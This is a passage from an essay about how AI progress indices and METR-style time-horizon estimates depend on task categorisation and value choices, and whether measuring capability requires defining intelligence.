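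The result also depends on how a measure divides work into categories. Suppose an index gives equal weight to four kinds of work and AI leads in one of them, so its share is 25 per cent. If the company splits that kind of work into three categories, AI leads in three out of six and its share rises to 50 per cent, even though nobody is working differently.

A single index of many benchmarks treats different abilities as amounts of one thing. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects any single scale of intelligence and warns against inferring broad ability from excellent results on one kind of task. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* drops the word but replaces it with "efficient cross-domain optimization", which is another definition.

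But choosing what to measure is different from defining intelligence. Followers of Legg and Hutter would disagree with followers of Pei Wang about whether a frozen model is intelligent, yet both could accept that it completes half of a set of 12-hour tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues show that the choice of tasks involves values. A regulator can state those values directly, for instance by saying that it measures research speed because fast progress leaves little time for safety work. The regulator doesn't have to say what intelligence is, and people can dispute its reason without disputing the measurement.

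Measuring a whole company also addresses part of Chollet's objection. METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic includes the effects of Anthropic's people, computers and experiments, so a bottleneck in any of them should show up as slower progress. But the estimate applies to the company, and we can infer little from it about how good any one model would be at improving itself.

The charge that people smuggle in a definition of intelligence is strongest when they draw wider conclusions. The claim "Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast on well-specified tasks" doesn't require a definition of intelligence, but "AI is becoming intelligent twice as fast" does, along with evidence that other abilities rise at the same rate. Chalmers treats the correlation between these abilities as an open question, and Anthropic's index and METR's estimates do not test it.

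It is harder for builders of self-rewriting systems to leave intelligence undefined than it is for forecasters. If a system keeps only the rewrites that raise its time horizon, it will tend to lose abilities that the time horizon doesn't measure, whether or not anyone calls them part of intelligence.
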